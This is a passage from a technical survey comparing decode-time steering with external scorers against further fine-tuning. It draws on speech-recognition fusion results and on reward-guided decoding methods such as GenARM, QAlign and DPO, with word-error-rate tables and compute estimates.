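The language model learns to leave out the preferences that the reward model supplies. In the earlier political example, the rewards were 1 for a left-leaning response and 2 for a neutral one. If 23% of the training responses are neutral and $w$ = 1, the language model on its own will give neutral responses only 10% of the time. The system behaves like its training data while the reward model is attached. Removing the reward model leaves a language model that is less aligned than the data it was trained on. This follows from the algebra and is not an experimental result, but *Simple Fusion*'s translator and Michel and colleagues' recogniser both did worse than ordinary models once their scorers were removed.

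Training the scorer to fit a frozen generator keeps the generator from depending on the scorer. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) takes this approach in a system that recommends products by generating a short series of codes for each one. A small scoring network reads the generator's hidden states and gives each possible next code a reward, which the program adds during beam search. The generator's weights stay fixed, so it works as before if the developer removes the scorer. The scorer, however, depends on the hidden states of that particular generator, so a new generator would need a new scorer.

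## Decode-time steering compared with further training

A developer who can attach an external scorer can often train the generator further instead. The better choice depends partly on how good the generator already is, because a better generator makes fewer mistakes for a scorer to correct. Speech researchers have measured this by training a recogniser on increasing amounts of data from a new domain and attaching the same language model each time.

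### Ten hours of speech

McDermott and colleagues continued training their YouTube recogniser on transcribed Voice Search queries, using between 10 and 21,000 hours of speech. They then added their language model for search queries. The word error rates, in percent, were:

| Voice Search speech used in training | Recogniser alone | Shallow fusion | Density ratio, equal weights | Best weight for shallow fusion |
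|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 14.5 | 13.0 | 0.3 |
| 10 hours | 12.5 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 0.2 |
| 100 hours | 10.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 hours | 9.5 | 8.8 | 8.5 | 0.2 |
| 21,000 hours | 7.8 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 0.1 |

Further training on ten hours of speech, or about 10,000 queries, reduced the error rate to 12.5% without a second model. The density ratio method with separate weights reached the same rate, but used a language model trained on 2,100 times as many queries. One likely reason is that a language model can correct only the recogniser's expectations about text, while further training also adapts the recogniser to new microphones and speaking styles.

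The language model still greatly reduced the amount of transcribed speech needed. With the density ratio method, 10 hours of speech gave a lower error rate than 100 hours without it, and 100 hours with it gave a lower rate than 1,000 without it. In this range, the extra text lowered the error rate slightly more than a tenfold increase in transcribed speech did.

The relative benefit shrank at every step. Shallow fusion removed 17% of the errors before the extra training, 12% after 10 hours, 7% after 1,000 hours and about 1% after 21,000 hours. That last improvement is only about 33 words in the test set. The benefit of the density ratio with equal weights fell from 26% to 5%; with separate weights, it started at over 28%. The best weight for shallow fusion also fell, from 0.3 to 0.1, so an engineer who improves a recogniser but keeps the old fusion weight will probably give the language model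 too much influence.

By the last row of the table, the recogniser had been trained on the same 21,000 hours of speech whose transcripts were used to train the language model, so the language model added no new text. That row therefore doesn't show that a strong recogniser can't benefit from a language model. The later rows may also understate the benefit of subtraction, because McDermott and colleagues kept subtracting the score of a language model trained on YouTube transcripts after the recogniser had adapted to search queries.

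### New text for a strong recogniser

Koch and colleagues let a recogniser and a language model learn from the same source of plain text. A synthesiser read some of the text aloud, and the recogniser trained on equal amounts of real and synthetic speech. The word error rates on the harder LibriSpeech test recordings, in percent, were:

| Recogniser's training data | Recogniser alone | With the language model during the search |
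|---|---|---|
| Real speech | 5.33 | 4.27 |
| Real and synthetic speech | 4.44 | 3.70 |

The language model alone helped slightly more than the synthetic speech alone, and using both helped most. Peyser and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a recogniser and a synthesiser jointly. In Koch and colleagues' test, the language model removed 20% of the errors before the recogniser was trained on synthetic speech and 17% afterwards. The recogniser had apparently picked up only a small part of the information in the language model.

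In *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate*, Zeineldeen and colleagues asked whether external language models still help modern speech recognisers. The language model helped their CTC recogniser less as the audio windows got longer, but the benefit levelled off instead of disappearing. It removed 56% of the errors with 0.3-second windows, 48% at 1.2 seconds, 32% at 4.8 seconds and about 24% from 9.6 seconds upwards, close to the 22% for full recordings. Adding the language model did not make up for a weak generator. The error rate was 18.05% with 0.3-second windows and a language model, compared with 5.00% with the full recording and no language model.

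The remaining benefit seems to depend on how much extra text the language model was trained on. LibriSpeech comes with about 80 times as much plain text as transcripts. For a set of Spanish conversations and other speech, Zeineldeen and colleagues had only about six times as much. Among the better language models, halving the perplexity removed about 17% of the errors on LibriSpeech but only 3% on the Spanish recordings. They think the amount of extra text is a likely reason, although the two tests also differ in language and style of speech. With an attention encoder-decoder, improving the language model made little difference until it predicted text better than the recogniser's internal language model.

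### Large language models as scorers

Large language models have read far more text than any set of transcripts contains, so they should still have something to add. But they are slow to run at every step of a beam search, and they usually divide text into different tokens from the recogniser's. Hori, Kocour and colleagues (2025), in *Delayed Fusion*, handle both problems by letting the language model's score arrive late:

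1. The beam search extends its partial transcripts and drops the weakest ones, without waiting for the large model to score the newest words.
2. When a word is complete, the program divides it again into the large model's tokens.
3. The large model scores the new words in all the surviving transcripts at once, and the program adds the weighted scores to their totals. These totals affect which transcripts survive the next steps.

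They tested this on audiobooks, with a CTC recogniser and with the same recogniser plus an attention decoder. The table gives the word error rate on the harder recordings, followed by the *real-time factor*, which is the decoding time divided by the length of the recording:

| Language model | CTC | CTC with attention decoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.41%, 0.018 | 5.64%, 0.051 |
| Small, 9 million parameters | 5.95%, 0.082 | 5.61%, 0.091 |
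| OpenLLaMA, 3 billion | 5.68%, 0.115 | 5.35%, 0.146 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 5.63%, 0.142 | 5.22%, 0.169 |

The small language model used ordinary shallow fusion and was trained only on the recogniser's own transcripts. It helped the CTC recogniser, but hardly helped once there was an attention decoder, which had already been trained on the same text. Mistral removed 12% of the errors from the weaker system and still removed 7% from the stronger one. The scorer with new information therefore kept much more of its value when the generator improved.

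Improving the generator by adding the attention decoder reduced the error rate about as much as adding Mistral did, but added only roughly a quarter as much decoding time.

The large model did not have to run often. When OpenLLaMA scored the CTC transcripts only once every 3.84 seconds of audio, the error rate was 5.78% and the real-time factor fell from 0.115 to 0.041. Rescoring ten complete transcripts had a lower real-time factor, 0.029, but a higher error rate, 6.03%.

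#### Size and subject

A large language model is not automatically a better scorer than a small one trained on the right text. Zeineldeen and colleagues compared a 422-million-parameter model that had learned only from LibriSpeech's text with two general Qwen2 models. They report perplexity per word here, because the models use different tokens. The results on the harder development recordings were:

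| Language model | Perplexity per word | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.02 |
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion parameters | 355.5 | 4.42 |
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion | 250.6 | 4.29 |
| LibriSpeech model, 0.4 billion | 54.5 | 3.75 |
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion, adapted | – | 3.76 |
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion, adapted | – | 3.65 |

The adapted versions were trained further on LibriSpeech's text and used the recogniser's vocabulary. Even so, the larger one beat the specialised model by only 0.1 points. Versions trained on the same text with their original vocabulary had perplexities close to the specialised model's but did worse at recognition.

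Perplexity was also misleading because it depended on formatting. When Zeineldeen and colleagues used a line break to mark the end of a sentence, the perplexity of both unadapted Qwen2 models fell by more than half, but their error rates did not change. An engineer choosing a large language model by perplexity could easily mistake a formatting difference for a difference in quality.

### Training the language model into the recogniser

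Many new recognisers start from a large language model and train it to accept audio. This is training-time integration on a large scale, and one might expect it to make fusion unnecessary. Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Speech*, compared the two approaches using the same Qwen2 models and 25,000 hours of varied English speech. The word error rates on test recordings from the same collection, in percent, were:

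| Size of Qwen2 | Trained into the recogniser | The same, with a CTC score added | CTC recogniser with shallow fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 6.64 | 5.94 | 5.82 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.03 | 5.80 | 5.80 |
| 7 billion | 6.13 | 6.05 | 5.73 |

Shallow fusion matched or beat the integrated recogniser at every size. The integrated version also needed a second score, because without one it sometimes skipped words or kept repeating a phrase. An attention encoder-decoder trained from scratch, with no large language model, had an error rate of 5.93%. The language model's earlier training therefore gave the integrated recogniser little or no advantage.

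The result changed on a public leaderboard with a wider range of speech. Both systems used the smallest Qwen2 model, and the integrated one included the CTC score:

| Test set | Shallow fusion (%) | Integrated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 1.52 | 1.95 |
| LibriSpeech, harder | 2.99 | 3.79 |
| European Parliament | 6.00 | 6.23 |
| TED talks | 4.11 | 4.24 |
| GigaSpeech, mixed sources | 12.95 | 11.59 |
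| Company earnings calls | 5.62 | 4.45 |
| Meetings, distant microphones | 21.11 | 20.06 |
| Earnings calls, accented speech | 34.19 | 30.01 |
| Average | 11.06 | 10.29 |

Shallow fusion did better on the three sets that resembled its training data and on TED talks, and the integrated recogniser did better on the other four. About two-thirds of the difference in the average comes from the accented earnings calls. Schmitt and colleagues do not determine the cause. A fusion weight that suits speech like the training data may have been wrong for the unfamiliar recordings, as it was in Ma and colleagues' Mandarin tests.

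#### Adding the weights instead of the scores

Even a speech recogniser built on a large language model can gain from an external language model. In *Merging the Knowledge of LLMs for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Futami and Kawahara (2026) turned a Llama 3.2 model with about one billion parameters into a recogniser for audiobooks, and separately trained another copy on the text of earnings calls. Shallow fusion with this second copy reduced the recogniser's word error rate on earnings calls from 11.2% to 9.1%.

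They also tried to get this benefit without running a second model. Because all the models start from the same weights $\theta_0$, each one can be written as $\theta_0$ plus the changes made in training. *Model merging* combines these changes:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \Delta_{\mathrm{recogniser}} + \lambda_t\, \Delta_{\mathrm{target\ text}} - \lambda_s\, \Delta_{\mathrm{source\ text}}.$$

This is the density ratio formula with weights in place of log-probabilities. The results were:

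| | WER (%) | Parameters (billions) | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 11.2 | 1.4 | 0.40 |
| Merging | 10.6 | 1.4 | 0.40 |
| Rescoring five transcripts | 9.8 | 2.4 | 0.41 |
| Shallow fusion | 9.1 | 2.4 | 0.49 |
| Density ratio | 9.0 | 3.4 | 0.56 |
| Merging and density ratio | 8.8 | 3.4 | 0.55 |

Merging added no computation at decode time but gave less than a third of the improvement from shallow fusion. Futami and Kawahara could not get more by raising $\lambda_t$, because the recogniser then stopped working. Merging changes the weights of the network that processes the audio, whereas shallow fusion leaves that network intact and only adds log-probabilities to its output scores.

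Rescoring seems to offer the best trade-off in this table, with two-thirds of shallow fusion's gain for almost no extra time. However, it requires enough memory for the second model and several candidates to choose from.

### The same preferences, used in two ways

In alignment, the equivalent of training on target speech is to train the language model on people's preferences. One common method, *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), is a form of reinforcement learning that raises a reward model's score. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It uses the identity behind emulated fine-tuning to replace the reward with β times the difference in log-probability between the tuned model $\pi$ and its starting point $P$. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, it minimises

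$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{P(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{P(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The identity also contains an unknown constant for each prompt, but this is the same for both responses, so it cancels.

Wang, Lin and colleagues point out that fine-tuning and reward-guided decoding are both ways to approximate the tilted distribution. They differ in how closely they approximate it and how much computation they need. A fair comparison should therefore use the same preference data and starting model for both methods, and count the computation each one uses.

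Xu and colleagues come close to this with GenARM. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with DPO and another as GenARM's scorer, each for one pass through the same conversations. GPT-4 then compared responses to 300 prompts. The table also includes three methods that use an ordinary reward model. Two of these are CARDS, which generates short segments until it finds one with a high reward, and Transfer-Q, which extends each of ten possible next tokens by 20 more before scoring it.

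| Steering method | Wins against DPO (%) | Losses (%) | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 48.0 | 45.1 | 0.06 |
| CARDS | 37.9 | 54.0 | 0.68 |
| Transfer-Q | 31.0 | 63.6 | 1.02 |
| ARGS | 24.4 | 70.7 | 0.06 |

GenARM's 2.9-point lead over DPO could easily be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 5.6 points with 300 prompts. So GenARM and DPO tied, and the other three methods lost to DPO. Scoring partial text accurately seems to matter more here than using more computation, because the two slowest methods were among those that lost.

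Despite this tie, steering takes more computation overall. Training the scorer took about as much work as DPO, since both used the same model and data, but GenARM then has to run two models of the same size while DPO runs only one. Xu and colleagues don't report a time for the DPO model, but it should take about half as long per token as GenARM.

Fair comparisons with PPO are harder to find. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues compared GenARM with reinforcement learning on two preferences, helpfulness and harmlessness. The reinforcement learning models had to be trained separately for each balance between the two, while GenARM only needed different weights on its two scorers. GPT-4 rated the two approaches similarly. The experiment is good evidence that steering is a convenient way to adjust such a balance, but it didn't compare total computation.

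### More computation for each question

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, compared DPO with a method that spends much more time on each response. QAlign samples from the tilted distribution by repeatedly revising a response:

1. The program picks a random position in the current response $y$.
2. The language model rewrites everything after that position, which gives a new response $y'$.
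3. The program accepts the new response with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; e^{(r(y') - r(y))/\beta}\, \frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right\},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

For example, if the new response has the same length and its reward is lower by β, the program accepts it 37% of the time. The language model writes the revisions, so its probabilities cancel and don't appear in the formula. QAlign can therefore steer a model whose owner provides only the text it generates.

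After many revisions, the program picks the most common answer or, for open-ended questions, the response most similar to the others. More computation brings the samples closer to a tilted distribution with a fixed β, whereas increasing N in best-of-N optimizes the reward more strongly.

Faria and Smith started from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and used the same preference dataset for DPO and to train QAlign's reward model. They tested both methods on maths, general knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions. To equalise the computation per question, they sampled many answers from the DPO model and took the most common one. QAlign still had a lower average error rate.

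This comparison leaves out the computation used for training. Faria and Smith estimate that DPO took about $1.75 \times 10^{19}$ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so an 8-billion-parameter model could generate about 1.1 billion tokens with the same computation. If QAlign generates an extra 50,000 tokens per question, it will reach that total after about 22,000 questions, even without counting the reward model's computation.

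DPO may also have been at a disadvantage, because it trains a model to write one good response rather than a good set of answers to vote on. *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) derives training objectives for the strategy that will be used at test time, and reports substantially larger gains from extra computation than standard training gives. A model trained this way would be a stronger baseline to compare with QAlign.

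### Small scorers and large generators

The economic case for steering is stronger when the scorer is much smaller than the generator. Xu and colleagues tested this on Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They trained a single 7-billion-parameter scorer and used it to steer all three, while the DPO versions had required training at each size. A standard set of 805 prompts gave these results:

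- At 7 billion parameters, GenARM did better than DPO.
- At 13 billion, it nearly matched DPO.
- At 70 billion, it closed more than 70% of the gap between the untuned model and its DPO version.

The small scorer fell further behind DPO as the generator grew, but it still helped a generator ten times its size. At every generator size, it also did better than choosing the best of 16 responses with an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model. Proxy tuning had closed 88% of a similar gap at 70 billion parameters, although with different models and tests.

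These results differ from those in speech, where a language model worse than the recogniser's internal one added almost nothing. A small reward model may contain much less information than the generator overall, but it can still add information the generator lacks about which responses people preferred. Hori and colleagues' small language model had no such advantage over the recogniser with an attention decoder.

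*DiffPO* (2025) uses a model with 2 to 9 billion parameters to rewrite the generator's text rather than score it, much as a denoising language model corrects a transcript. The paper reports consistent improvements for generators with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and better alignment than strong training-based methods. However, a small rewriter may lose knowledge or reasoning that only the large generator had. This is less likely when an external model's score is added to the generator's own.

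Some comparisons are missing because researchers lack the resources to run them. Xu and colleagues also steered a 65-billion-parameter Alpaca model using two 7-billion-parameter scorers, one for each preference, but couldn't train the large model itself. The experiment shows that small scorers can improve a large model, but not how much quality a developer gives up by not training it.

### When steering costs less

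A rough calculation shows when the savings in training outweigh the cost of running a second model. Suppose the generator has $N$ parameters and the scorer $M$, and training processes $T$ tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and running a model takes about two. If the system then generates $D$ tokens, the extra costs are:

- $6NT$ for fine-tuning the generator
- $6MT + 2MD$ for training the scorer and running it alongside the generator

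These are equal when

$$D = 3T\left(\frac{N}{M} - 1\right).$$

If the two models are the same size, $D$ is zero and steering never saves computation. With a 70-billion-parameter generator and a 7-billion-parameter scorer, $D$ is 27 times $T$. If training processes 100 million tokens, steering uses less total computation until the generator has produced 2.7 billion tokens, or about nine million responses of 300 tokens. A popular service would soon pass that point, but a small company might never reach it.

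The estimate leaves out several requirements, including the memory needed to train a large model, which can rule out fine-tuning. It also covers only one set of preferences. With 100 groups of users who want different things, a developer would have to train 100 generators or 100 scorers, so the savings from small scorers would be 100 times as large.

Actual running times can differ greatly from such estimates. Xu and colleagues measured 0.06 seconds per token for ARGS with 7-billion-parameter models. Lin and Zhang needed more than two minutes for each ARGS response of at most 150 tokens, or at least 0.8 seconds per token, with models of about the same size. The difference probably comes mostly from the software. On MMLU-Pro questions, which need longer answers, their times per question were:

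| Method | Minutes per question |
|---|---|
| ARGS | 14.6 |
| Best of 64 responses | 12.9 |
| Rejection sampling | 5.7 |
| Lin and Zhang's method | 3.7 |

Their own method was the fastest on these questions because it steers only where the generator is uncertain, but it was slower than ARGS on short conversational answers. Speech engineers similarly reduced computing time by having a large language model score the transcripts only every few seconds.

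Fine-tuning and steering can also share the work. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* describes decoding-time realignment, which imitates DPO models with different values of β without training each one. If $P$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the tuned one, the identity behind DPO suggests the score

$$\log P(y \mid x) + c\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x)\big].$$

Setting $c$ to 0.5 halves the strength of the tuning, and setting it to 2 doubles it. A developer could use this to find a good strength and then train one final model at that strength, which would avoid running two models for every user.

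### Unfamiliar prompts

GenARM's tie with DPO and QAlign's lead don't show which approach works better on prompts unlike those in the preference data. Both a tuned model and a scorer may generalise badly. Fine-tuning may change the model's behaviour only on familiar prompts, while a scorer acts on every response but may give scores that mean little on unfamiliar prompts.

The closest evidence comes from Lin and Zhang's tests with harmful requests. ARGS reduced compliance by about 11 percentage points in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had already been through preference training, so steering can help where earlier training has failed. But the test doesn't compare the two approaches fairly, because the reward model was trained on newer preference data than the generator.

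The benefit was also much smaller with weaker models. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and a less capable reward model, ARGS reduced compliance only from 67.8% to 64.8%. It lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy from 39.5% to 37.3%, although it had raised accuracy for the larger model.

A fair test would use the same preference pairs to train a generator with DPO and to train a scorer, and would choose the steering weight using familiar prompts. It would then compare the two systems on a new subject or language without changing the weight. Schmitt and colleagues' leaderboard results are a reason to run this test, since the approach that did better on familiar speech did worse on most of the unfamiliar recordings.
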